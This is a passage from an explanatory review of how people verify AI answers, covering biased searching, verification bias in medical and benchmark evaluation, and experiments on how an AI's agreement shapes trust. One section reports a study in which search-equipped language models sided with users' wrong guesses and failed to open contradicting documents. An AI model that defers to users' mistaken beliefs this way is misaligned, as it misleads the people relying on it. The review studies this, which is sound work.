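In both studies, some clinicians also abandoned a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it. In the ear study, clinicians changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one 46 times after AI support, and in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their first answer. Those 33 cases made up about 4% of all agreements, whereas lay users of a symptom checker changed their diagnosis after 1.2% of agreements. In the Barrett's study, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision despite a correct suggestion from the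 AI. The clinicians may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI, since doctors who read the same image twice don't always reach the same answer.

The 12 radiologists in the COPD experiment fit the general pattern, though they were too few to prove much. None based a first impression on the AI's verdict, and they ignored contradictions more often than the novices did, including when the AI was right. Ten of the 12 diagnosed correctly without the AI, and eight did so when its verdict was wrong. Some of those it misled had looked carefully and then found a diagnosis that fitted both their own view and the AI's.

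Other evidence on whether experience protects people from bad advice is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of research on medical AI, cites studies in which experts and more confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which incorrect AI suggestions about mammograms made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. Experts may also underestimate how much bad advice affects them. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), an interview study about detecting skin cancer, many participants saw AI as a way to improve the accuracy of less experienced colleagues. Many clinicians saw it as a way to validate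 decisions they had already made.

An expert has more reason than a novice to stick with their own answer when an AI disagrees. Suppose an expert answers 900 of the earlier 1,000 questions correctly, compared with the original user's 700, while the AI still gets 800 right and their errors are independent. The expert and the AI disagree on 260 questions, and the expert is right on 180 of them (69%). The original user was right in only 37% of disagreements. The expert and the AI are both wrong on 20 questions, compared with 60 for the original user and the AI.

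Expertise can therefore reduce false confirmation simply because experts make fewer mistakes for the AI to confirm. That advantage shrinks if the same cases are hard for both experts and AI, and none of these studies shows that experts are more careful than novices when checking an answer they already agree with.

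## How the search for evidence can favour the expected answer

When someone searches for evidence to check an answer, the wording of the search affects what they find. If the tenant types "landlord can't charge for repainting", she will tend to get pages that agree with her, whereas "when can a landlord charge for repainting" will tend to bring up the exceptions.

Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, compared two Google searches. "Is Sheffield an unsafe city?" brought up a ranking of Sheffield as the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire. Sheffield is the only major city there. "Is Sheffield a safe city?" brought up a claim that it was one of the safest in the UK. Stafford stopped after this one example, which showed the expected difference, and posted it online. People replied that they had tried the same thing and found no such difference.

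A search is biased if the searcher's belief steers it towards evidence for that belief, and poor if it would mislead anyone who ran it, whatever they believed. Even if the user in the example with 1,000 questions checks every answer, the number they get right depends on what their searches find. If each search only turns up support for the user's own belief, they will finish with the same 700 right answers as without the AI. If they paste the AI's answers into a search engine and always find support for them, they will finish with the AI's 800. If their searches always found the truth, they would get all 1,000 right.

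Some people look for sources that support the AI's answer. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described searching Google for "reputable sources that echo what AI is saying".

### From belief to query to conclusion

The best evidence that beliefs influence searches comes from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), which reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 751 people rated how healthy they thought caffeine was and then wrote a Google search to learn more. Other people rated whether each search leaned towards benefits or risks. Half of the participants ran their own search, and the rest all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". All the participants then rated caffeine again.

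People who had a more favourable view of caffeine wrote searches that leaned more towards its benefits, though the correlation was only 0.22. People whose initial belief was one point higher ended, on average, 0.64 points higher after running their own searches and 0.55 points higher after the broad search. A four-point gap between two people would therefore shrink to about 2.6 points after their own searches and 2.2 points after the broad one.

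Every step in the chain is present, but the combined effect is small. The researchers estimate that the direction of the search accounts for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Most of the persistence of belief must come from something else, such as people having good reasons for their opinion or giving little weight to a few minutes on Google.

People's prior beliefs are only weakly related to how they word their searches, partly because most searches don't favour either answer. When 768 people wrote searches on six topics, the share that favoured one answer ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The correlation between the direction of the search and prior belief ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. It was higher (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded their search to confirm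 their belief, and excluding them made little difference, so people can apparently search in ways that find support for a belief without intending to.

A search that does favour one answer can have a large effect on beliefs. In six further studies, Leung and Urminsky told people what to type, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". The difference between the two groups' beliefs afterwards ranged from 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) to 1.39 (nuclear energy). When the researchers showed another 251 people identical results under different search terms, beliefs didn't differ, so the change must have come from the results rather than the search terms. In a laboratory version, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

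Answers from ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, had similar effects when the queries were one-sided, even though the answers mentioned the other side. Beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy each differed by about half a standard deviation. This effect was about the same as Google's for gas prices, larger for crime rates and much smaller for nuclear energy. Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes broadened the query, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but the caffeine result appeared there too.

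The experiments with assigned searches show that wording matters. They do not show that people are biased, because chance decided what each person typed. People's own searches can also lean against what they would like to be true, as when a coffee drinker looks up only the dangers of coffee. In another caffeine study, people who saw results for their own search ended up about as negative as those who saw results for "caffeine health risks".

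### Prompting people and broadening results

Searching more doesn't seem to fix the problem. In a study of 130 people, those who searched a second time ended up at least as close to their initial beliefs as those who searched only once. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Prompting people to consider the opposite search worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked half of them beforehand how their beliefs might have differed with the opposite search. The two groups ended 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale without this prompt, and 0.87 points apart with it. The researchers stress that the gap remained, but halving it with one question is a decent result. The study probably overstates how well the prompt would work in practice, though, since people who write their own search may not notice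 that it has an opposite.

The researchers had more success when they changed the search results without asking users to do anything differently. They asked 770 people to search for how thinking abilities change with age, and secretly gave some of them balanced results instead of the ones they had asked for. Beliefs about ageing, where higher numbers are more positive, averaged 3.88 with the balanced results and 3.28 with the results of people's own searches. An experiment with 793 people found nearly the same difference between a chatbot that gave several perspectives and one that gave the most relevant answer to each person's question, at about the same length. In both experiments, people found the broader information just as useful and relevant.

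These experiments show that broader results change beliefs, but not whether the new beliefs are more accurate. They also compare group averages after the search, so the caffeine experiment, which collected ratings before and after, remains the better evidence that broad results reduce the influence of prior beliefs. Balanced results can do harm when one side is wrong. Leung and Urminsky give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, where a broader search could expose some users to misinformation they would otherwise have missed.

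### When a search raises belief in false news

In five experiments between 2019 and 2021, described in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge popular news articles. Most of the articles were only a few days old, and professional fact-checkers had also judged them. Encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. The rise was about 7 points in three experiments where people judged the same article before and after searching, and 10.7 points in the last experiment, which required a Google search.

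A browser extension in that last experiment recorded what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, but searches for the famine without that word never did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it leads to what researchers call a data void, where only low-quality sources are available.

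Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't control what Google returned, so this comparison can't prove that the unreliable sites caused the false beliefs.

This is mainly evidence that people search poorly. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste the headline into their search. People whose politics matched an article's slant were slightly more likely to see unreliable sites, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.083). Confirmation bias also can't easily explain why people switched from right answers to wrong ones. In one experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false switched to calling it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it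 false.

Searching also made people believe true articles more, by 15 points in the last experiment, so whether it helps overall depends on how much of what people check is false. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a clearer verdict, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

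Someone who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine takes the same risk, and some evaluators' research has made them more confident in wrong AI answers. But a chatbot's mistake may not contain a phrase as distinctive as "engineered famine", and there may be no network of websites repeating it.

### What Elsweiler and colleagues tested

In their introduction, Yazan and colleagues present their suspicion about answers that confirm people's beliefs as fact, citing *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025). If it were established, it would nearly answer the question of selective verification.

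*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* doesn't establish that people leave AI answers that confirm their beliefs unchecked, though they may. Elsweiler and colleagues studied false news articles, not AI answers. They asked every participant to search, so they couldn't see who would have chosen not to, and they didn't measure what participants believed about the claim beforehand. The closest support is a sentence in the literature review, based on four other works, about users favouring search results that fit their beliefs.

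The researchers tested how the wording of a search affects its results. They began with 765 searches from the last of Aslett and colleagues' experiments. People who correctly identified an article as false had searched more times than those who did not (1.82 on average, against 1.53), had found slightly more reliable sources and had borrowed fewer words from the headline. Prior beliefs may partly explain the borrowing. Someone who already doubts that a famine is "engineered" has a reason to leave the word out. Some of what looks like poor searching could therefore be biased searching, but this can't be checked without a record of what people believed beforehand.

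Elsweiler and colleagues then had an AI model write searches for the same 17 articles, working from the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full text. In every case, the results had an average reliability score of 94 or 95 out of 100. The articles were over two years old by then, and many of the unreliable pages had probably disappeared.

Finally, the researchers asked 200 people to check a new false article and gave most of them one of four search tips, such as using their own words. The tips made no significant difference to the reliability of the search results. Among people told to read all the search results before writing their next search, 78% identified the article as false, compared with 60% of those who got no tip. But each group had only about 40 people, the researchers hadn't planned to test this difference, and people given the other three tips did slightly worse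 than those with no tip.

### Searching by conversation

People tend to write to chatbots in whole sentences, which leave more room for opinion than keywords do. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether this makes searching more one-sided. They asked 115 Americans to research a controversial issue, such as universal health care, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced set of documents. In a second experiment, they added chatbots that supported or opposed the user's view.

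They measured bias by subtracting the share of queries that leaned against the person's view from the share that leaned towards it.

| System | Lean towards the person's own view |
|---|---|
| Search engine | 1.5% |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.0% |
| Neutral chatbot with references | 16.2% |
| Chatbot that shared the person's view | 42.9% |
| Chatbot that opposed the person's view | 12.3% |

People made about three and a half queries each, so a 15% lean is roughly half a query per person. This is evidence of biased search, but the comparison with the search engine probably exaggerates how much bias the chatbot adds. Search engine users still had to choose which articles to open, and on average they clicked on 4.5 that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. They may express through their clicks some of the bias that chatbot users express through their questions.

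The neutral chatbots didn't shift people's attitudes or make their essays more one-sided than the search engine did, but their users afterwards more strongly preferred an article that agreed with them over one that disagreed. The chatbot that shared people's views moved their attitudes 0.27 points further in the same direction on a six-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot that opposed people's views did little to balance their queries, though their essays tended to be less one-sided.

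Later research has mostly extended this result rather than retested it. *ConSearcher* (2026), a paper on searching online communities, still relies on Sharma and colleagues for the claim that conversational search makes people more selective. Leung and Urminsky's experiments show that asking a chatbot one-sided questions changes beliefs, but they don't compare how people word questions for chatbots and for search engines.

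According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), chatbots now decide when to search, and they write their own increasingly specific queries. A user's belief can therefore bias a search the user never sees.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with questions about invented people and events, which the AI models had to answer by searching a small set of documents. In some trials, the user added a wrong guess and asked the model to check it. This request cut accuracy by 43.5 and 42 percentage points for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and by 21.5 points for MiniMax M2.5. It had no detectable effect on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

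The models went wrong at different stages. The OpenAI models mostly failed to find the documents that contradicted the user. Qwen3-Next usually found them but often didn't open them. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them, but still seemed to side with the user in 45% of the cases where it did. When Xiao and Yu told MiniMax to look for evidence against its leading answer, it opened slightly more of the contradicting documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. The same instruction made GLM-5 30 points more accurate, with almost no change in what it opened.

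The search tool matched keywords, so a model that merely repeated the user's guess in its query would get more documents supporting that guess. Xiao and Yu can't separate this effect from a real bias in the model toward agreeing with the user.

Some people check one AI system against another. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted more AI sources gave more correct answers, but each person did no better on questions where they consulted more sources than on questions where they consulted fewer. The advantage may therefore come from differences between the people rather than from consulting more AI systems.

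## How unequal checking distorts estimates of accuracy and trust

People who use a chatbot regularly judge its reliability partly from the answers they have checked. If they check some kinds of answer more than others, that judgment can be badly wrong even when every check is correct.

In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the user checks 60% of the answers that contradict their beliefs and 10% of those that agree.

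| AI's answers | Total | Checked | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting | 380 | 228 | 84 | 56 |
| Agreeing | 620 | 62 | 6 | 54 |
| All | 1,000 | 290 | 90 | 110 |

The AI's real accuracy is 80%, with 200 errors in 1,000 answers. The user checks 290 answers and finds 90 of the errors. Their estimate of the AI's accuracy depends on how they treat the 710 answers they didn't check. If they count all of those as right, they estimate 91%. If they go only by the answers they checked, 200 of which were right, they estimate 69%.

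The first estimate is too high because it leaves out the 110 errors the user missed. The second is too low because nearly four-fifths of the checks went to contradicting answers, which are much more likely to be wrong.

So the same habit can lead users to trust an AI too much, because they think "I'd have noticed if it were often wrong." It can also lead them to trust it too little. A user who thinks "nearly a third of the answers I look up turn out to be wrong" may give up on an AI that is more accurate than they are.

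Some users will do something in between. They trust their own judgement, so they count an unchecked contradiction as an AI error and an unchecked agreement as a success. This gives 242 errors, or an accuracy of 76%, which is close to the true figure only because two mistakes partly cancel out. The user misses 54 errors they share with the AI and counts 96 correct answers as errors.

Checking more contradictions doesn't solve the problem. If the user checked all 380 and none of the agreements, the AI would look 86% accurate by the first method and 63% by the second.

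Unequal checking also favours an AI that makes the same mistakes as the user. Suppose a second AI is also 80% accurate but shares 120 errors with the user instead of 60. With the same checking rates, the user finds only 60 of its errors. It looks 94% accurate if the user counts unchecked answers as right, and 74% accurate if the user counts only checked answers. Both figures are higher than the first AI's, so the user would prefer the second AI, even though it can correct only 180 of the user's mistakes and the first can correct 240.

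### Correcting the estimate

A user who knows how often they checked each kind of answer can correct for the difference. They divide the errors they found in each group by the share of that group they checked:

84 / 0.6 + 6 / 0.1 = 140 + 60 = 200.

The user checked one in ten of the agreeing answers, so each error they found there represents ten errors among all the agreeing answers. They checked a larger share of the contradicting answers, so each error found there represents only about 1.7. Adding up the errors with these weights estimates the AI's total number of errors.

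The correction works only if the user knows both checking rates and neither is zero. Someone who never checks agreeing answers can't estimate how many of them are wrong. They may know that the AI made 140 errors in the contradicting answers, but the other 620 answers could contain anywhere from 0 to 620 errors. The AI's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 86%, and checking more contradicting answers can't narrow that range.

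People may not know their own checking rates very well, as the gap between reported and logged searches in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* suggests. If the user in the example had checked 10% of the agreeing answers but believed they had checked 20%, they would estimate 30 shared errors instead of 60.

The checked answers also have to be typical of their group. If the user picks agreeing answers that seem slightly odd, and errors are twice as common among those than in the group as a whole, they will find 12 errors in 62 checks and estimate 120 shared errors. If they pick answers that are easy to look up, and errors are half as common among those, they will estimate 30. Choosing answers at random within each group avoids this bias.

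### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of error verification bias. Doctors often have a cheap test for a disease and a definitive one, such as a biopsy, and they give the definitive test mainly to patients whose cheap test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that if researchers judge the cheap test only by patients who had both tests, its sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) will look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) will look too low.

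A user's disagreement with an AI works like a quick test for AI errors. In the example, the user disagreed with the AI on 140 of its 200 errors, so the test's sensitivity is 70%. But the user found only 90 of the errors, and 84 of those were in answers they disagreed with. If they estimate the sensitivity from the errors they found, they will get 93%.

The user has therefore misjudged both the AI's accuracy and their own ability to spot errors. The second mistake may do more harm, because it seems to justify the selective checking that caused it. Someone who believes they miss only 7% of errors, when they actually miss 30%, sees little reason to check the answers they agree with.

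The estimate of specificity, by contrast, is too low. The user agreed with 560 of the AI's 800 right answers (70%), but with only 56 of the 200 right answers they checked (28%). Judging by the checked answers alone, they would think they raise far more false alarms than they do.

In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction for verification bias. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, researchers group patients by whether they were positive or negative on the test being evaluated. In each group, they find the proportion of verified patients who have the disease and use it to estimate how many of the unverified patients have it.

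The user can do the same with the AI's answers. Of the 62 agreeing answers they checked, 6 were wrong (9.7%), so about 54 of the 558 unchecked ones should be wrong. Of the 228 contradicting answers they checked, 84 were wrong (36.8%), so about 56 of the 152 unchecked ones should be wrong. Adding the 90 errors already found gives an estimated total of 200. Dividing the errors found in each group by that group's checking rate gives the same total.

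Researchers have extended the method to cases where the decision to verify depends on several test results. Similarly, a user whose checking depends on topic as well as agreement could divide the answers into more groups, though each group would contain fewer checks.

The method assumes that the proportion of verified patients who have the disease is a fair guide to the proportion among unverified patients. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, this holds if doctors chose whom to verify using only the cheap test's result, but not if they also considered other information about the patient. People checking AI answers nearly always use other information, such as how plausible an answer sounds or how much depends on it.

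A second weakness is that few errors turn up in the group people rarely check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that the corrections fail when there are few false negatives, which are sick people the first test missed. Its example is the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a certain threshold, so researchers know little about how many of the others have cancer.

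A user who relies on disagreement to detect errors misses the ones they share with the AI. These shared errors are false negatives, and the estimate of 60 comes from finding just six of them. With a different random choice of 62 agreeing answers, the user could easily have found four or eight errors, and so estimated 40 or 80 shared errors. The AI's estimated accuracy would then be 82% or 78%, which are still much better estimates than 91% or 69%. But if the user had checked only 12 of the 620 agreeing answers, there would be a 29% chance of finding no errors, and the corrected estimate would then be no better than ignoring the agreements.

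**Weaker checks on agreeing answers.** Doctors sometimes verify every patient's result but use a weaker method when the initial test is negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, researchers relied on whether evidence of an embolism appeared later.

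Checking a test's positive results with a better method than its negative results makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An AI user does something similar if they open a source when the AI contradicts them but only reread the answer when it agrees. They may feel they have checked everything, but rereading won't reveal an error they already believe.

### When people re-examine only the conflicts

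Medical researchers sometimes compare a new test with an established but imperfect one. In discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, they run a third test only on samples where the first two disagree, and treat its result as correct.

Retesting only the samples on which the two tests disagree can raise the new test's measured accuracy but never lower it. A retest may turn a disagreement into a success for the new test, which seems fair when the established test was wrong. But nobody retests the samples on which both tests are wrong, so those still count as successes.

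The example shows this effect if the user takes the place of the established test and the AI takes the place of the new one. They agree on 62% of the questions. After someone settles all 380 disagreements correctly, the AI appears to be 86% accurate and the user 76%. Their 60 shared errors are counted as correct, so both figures are six points too high.

*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* reports this procedure for a test that detects several sexually transmitted infections. The new test conflicted with earlier results in 53 of 313 samples. Researchers ran a third test on 52 of those, and it agreed with the new test in 34.

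For chlamydia, the new test was positive for 28 of the 44 samples originally classed as positive (64%) and negative for the other 16. The third test agreed with the new one on six of those 16, and the paper reports a sensitivity of 34 out of 44 (77%). The third test used the same DNA preparation as before, so it could have repeated any error caused by a faulty preparation.

Discrepant analysis can even produce a perfect score. In *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, researchers used DNA sequencing to settle conflicts between a new test for chlamydia and gonorrhoea and another test. Only 11 urine samples gave conflicting results for chlamydia, and after sequencing those, the researchers reported that the new test had a sensitivity of 100% in urine. This procedure couldn't have revealed an infection that both tests missed, though the new test may well be excellent.

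*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, warns about discrepant resolution and gives special attention to the problems it causes. According to *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade report in The Gray Sheet on an earlier draft, the agency considered discrepant resolution alone an inadequate way to estimate a new test's value against an imperfect standard.

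**AI benchmarks.** Unequal checking can also distort the results of a benchmark, a set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to measure an AI model's accuracy. Answer keys contain mistakes, and the obvious way to find them is to check the questions where a good model's answer differs from the key.

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and its key is wrong on 50 of them. Two models each answer 900 questions correctly. The first model's errors are independent of the key's, so it shares five of them. The second model reproduces many of the misconceptions held by the people who wrote the key, and shares 30. Reviewers then re-examine every question on which a model and the key differ, and always reach the right answer.

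| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shared with the key | 5 | 30 |
| Real accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Score on the original key | 86% | 91% |
| Score after reviewing only its conflicts with the key | 90.5% | 93% |

The review reduces the error in the first model's score from four points to half a point. But it makes the second model's score less accurate, raising it from one point too high to three points too high.

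Publishing the corrected key spreads the distortion to other models' scores. Suppose the reviewers checked only the answers where the second model disagreed with the key. The new key still contains 30 mistakes, and the second model makes all of them. Another model that is also 90% accurate, with errors independent of the key's, would score 87.6% on this key, more than five points below the second model.

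Reviewing the questions where any of several models' answers differ from the answer key would expose more of the key's mistakes, but not those that all the models share. To estimate how many of these remain, reviewers would have to re-examine some questions where all the models' answers match the key.

### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Few users keep the records needed to correct their estimates, but users can always notice whether the AI agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) asked whether people can use this agreement to tell good advisers from bad ones without ever finding out who was right.

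The simplest way for a person to estimate an adviser's accuracy is to count the adviser as right when the two agree and wrong when they disagree. The adviser's apparent accuracy is then the rate at which they agree. If their errors are independent, this rate is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), where *a* is the person's accuracy and *b* is the adviser's.

The user in the example, who is right 70% of the time, would think the AI was 62% accurate instead of 80%. Even an AI that never made a mistake would agree with this user only 70% of the time, so it could never look more accurate than the user.

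The method can still rank advisers. For this user, each 10 points of accuracy adds 4 points of agreement, so a better AI agrees more often. For someone who is right 90% of the time, the same gain in accuracy adds 8 points. For someone guessing between two answers, it adds nothing, because they agree with good and bad advisers equally often.

A user who knew their own accuracy could even work backwards to the AI's. Rearranging the formula gives

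(0.62 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8,

which is exactly right. But this relies heavily on the assumptions. If the user thinks they are right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives the AI an accuracy of only 65%. And if the user and the AI share 120 errors, they agree on 74% of questions, and the calculation gives an accuracy of 110%.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give more weight to an adviser's agreement when they feel sure of their own answer, rather than just counting agreements. They can do this because they usually have some idea of when they are likely to be right. An adviser who disagrees with you is probably wrong if you are certain of your answer, but you learn very little from their disagreement if you are guessing.

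Suppose the user feels sure about 400 of the 1,000 questions and gets 95% of those right, but gets 53% of the other 600 right. An AI that is 80% accurate on both groups would agree with the user on 77% of the questions they feel sure about and 52% of the rest. The user can find the first figure, which is close to the AI's real accuracy, without checking any answers.

Users can judge an AI's accuracy by whether it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about, but only if their confidence is justified, the AI is about as accurate on those questions as on others, and they and the AI don't share mistakes. Popular misconceptions are a problem because people often feel sure of them. An AI that repeats them will agree with users on the questions where users give agreement the most weight.

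### Agreement with virtual advisers

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with volunteers who saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. The volunteers rated their confidence, heard an opinion from a virtual adviser and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was a photograph with a recorded voice, and the researchers controlled how often it was right. Half of the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the others got no such feedback. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that the volunteers were right about 71% of the time.

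The first experiment had 46 volunteers, and the advisers' errors were independent of theirs. Some advisers were right 80% of the time and others 60%. The more accurate advisers influenced the volunteers' confidence more, even without feedback. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each, they could have missed a modest one.

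In the second experiment, with another 46 people, the researchers made the advice depend on whether the volunteer was right. One adviser agreed with volunteers about 80% of the time but was only 60% accurate, because the adviser agreed slightly more often when the volunteer was wrong (83%) than when the volunteer was right (79%). A volunteer who is 70% sure of an answer should become only about 69% sure when this adviser agrees.

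Volunteers who got no feedback said they put more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, and their ratings showed no sign of tracking accuracy. But an adviser's agreement and accuracy both affected how much the advice changed volunteers' confidence in their answers, although agreement mattered more. Even volunteers who got feedback gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them more often.

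The third experiment tested whether volunteers' confidence matters. All the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with volunteers equally often overall. But when volunteers were right, one adviser agreed more often if they were confident, and another agreed more often if they were unsure. Without feedback, volunteers trusted the first of these advisers most, but with feedback they trusted the second most, whose advice was more useful.

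The evidence for the confidence rule is moderate. Without feedback, volunteers trusted the adviser who agreed when they were confident significantly more than a neutral one, but the difference in trust between that adviser and the one who agreed when they were unsure narrowly missed significance. Volunteers also trusted the neutral adviser slightly less than the one who agreed when they were unsure, which the rule doesn't predict.

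Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who learn whom to trust in this way. When the simulated people made independent errors, they learned to trust the more accurate ones. When half the population had one bias and half had the opposite bias, people came to trust those who shared their own. If they also chose their advisers by trust and rarely found out the truth, the two groups' biases sometimes grew more extreme. This happened even though nobody was unusually stubborn and everyone used a rule that works well when errors are independent.

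### Agreement with an AI

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge AI models the same way. Participants recruited online read about a real speed-dating encounter and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

In the first experiment, 301 people started with 20 cases that most people in a pilot study had felt confident about. The model matched the majority's prediction in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Lu and Yin kept its accuracy at 70% in every group by making it disagree with the majority equally often when the majority was right and when it was wrong. Participants did not learn whether any prediction was correct.

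Everyone then judged the same ten difficult cases and saw the same model predictions. People whose model had agreed with them most often were significantly more likely to switch to its answer than people whose model had agreed least. They also thought the model was more accurate and reliable. They relied on it more even when it was wrong, so the extra trust didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

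This is strong evidence that agreement itself creates trust, because the models differed in how often they agreed with people but not in how often they were right. It also suggests that users who come to trust an AI because it agrees with them may later accept its contradictions without checking. The experiment couldn't test this because it gave people no way to check the answers.

**Telling people the model's accuracy.** Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people, but after the first 20 cases told them that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. People now relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect.

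When people learned that the model was 80% accurate, they even seemed to rely on it slightly less if it had agreed with them more often, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. The arithmetic supports this explanation. Someone who agrees with an 80% accurate model on half of a set of yes-or-no questions can't have been right on more than 70% of them. Someone who agrees with it on 80% must have been right on at least 60% and may have been right on all of them.

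An accuracy figure can also mislead people if it comes from few cases, or from cases unlike the ones they will ask about next. A figure based on a user's own unequal checks has all the problems described above.

The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model when they felt confident made people rely on it less, but only if they had also felt confident when they agreed with it. If they felt unsure in most of the cases where they agreed, confident disagreements made no detectable difference.

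Lu and Yin think this could be a danger for people who feel they lack the skill for a task, since they may ignore the clearest warning available to them. This result is less certain than the others. The groups differed in how often people agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it on eight cases or fewer. Excluding people because of how they behaved during the experiment can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

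### When agreement makes people surer of themselves

An AI's agreement can also increase people's confidence in their own judgement without making them rely on the AI more. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years. The analysis included 493 people.

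The researchers used two models that were each 66% accurate overall. They chose ten hard cases on which the models gave opposite predictions, and for each case showed participants whichever prediction would produce the planned amount of agreement. The AI agreed with some participants on nine of the hard cases, with others on five and with the rest on one. Everyone also judged five easy cases. Only some participants learned what had happened to each defendant.

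Among people who got no feedback, those whose AI agreed with them on five hard cases were 0.38 points more confident in their predictive ability, on a five-point scale, than those whose AI agreed on one. Agreement on nine cases added about 0.17 points more, though the evidence for this second increase is weak. Among people who got feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

Agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the AI. People without feedback seemed to rely on it more after five agreements than after one, but nine agreements didn't increase reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have considered the AI redundant when it nearly always agreed with them.

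This seems to conflict with Lu and Yin's first experiment, but the two studies used different kinds of cases. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt confident, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were likely to be unsure. If people give more weight to agreement when they feel confident, agreement should affect trust in the AI less in Fogliato and colleagues' study. Fogliato and colleagues also told all participants that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them a reason to trust it besides agreement.

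People were right on only 45% of the hard cases, slightly worse than guessing. An AI's agreement with them on such cases is therefore almost no evidence that either is accurate. Participants were arguably right not to rely on the AI much more when it agreed with them, but the agreement didn't justify their increased confidence.

Feedback may also have reduced reliance simply because people saw the mistakes of a model that was only 66% accurate and trusted it less. Among people whose AI rarely agreed with them, those who had received feedback ended up agreeing with it in 66% of later cases, compared with 76% for those who hadn't.

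### Slow learning, even with complete feedback

People are slow to revise their opinion of an AI even when they learn whether each answer was right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated AI on three tasks, in random order. The AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. For each question, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

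The researchers compared these estimates with the results of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Under this rule, how much a person should change their estimate depends on how firm their initial opinion was. The researchers measured this firmness by asking people in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate.

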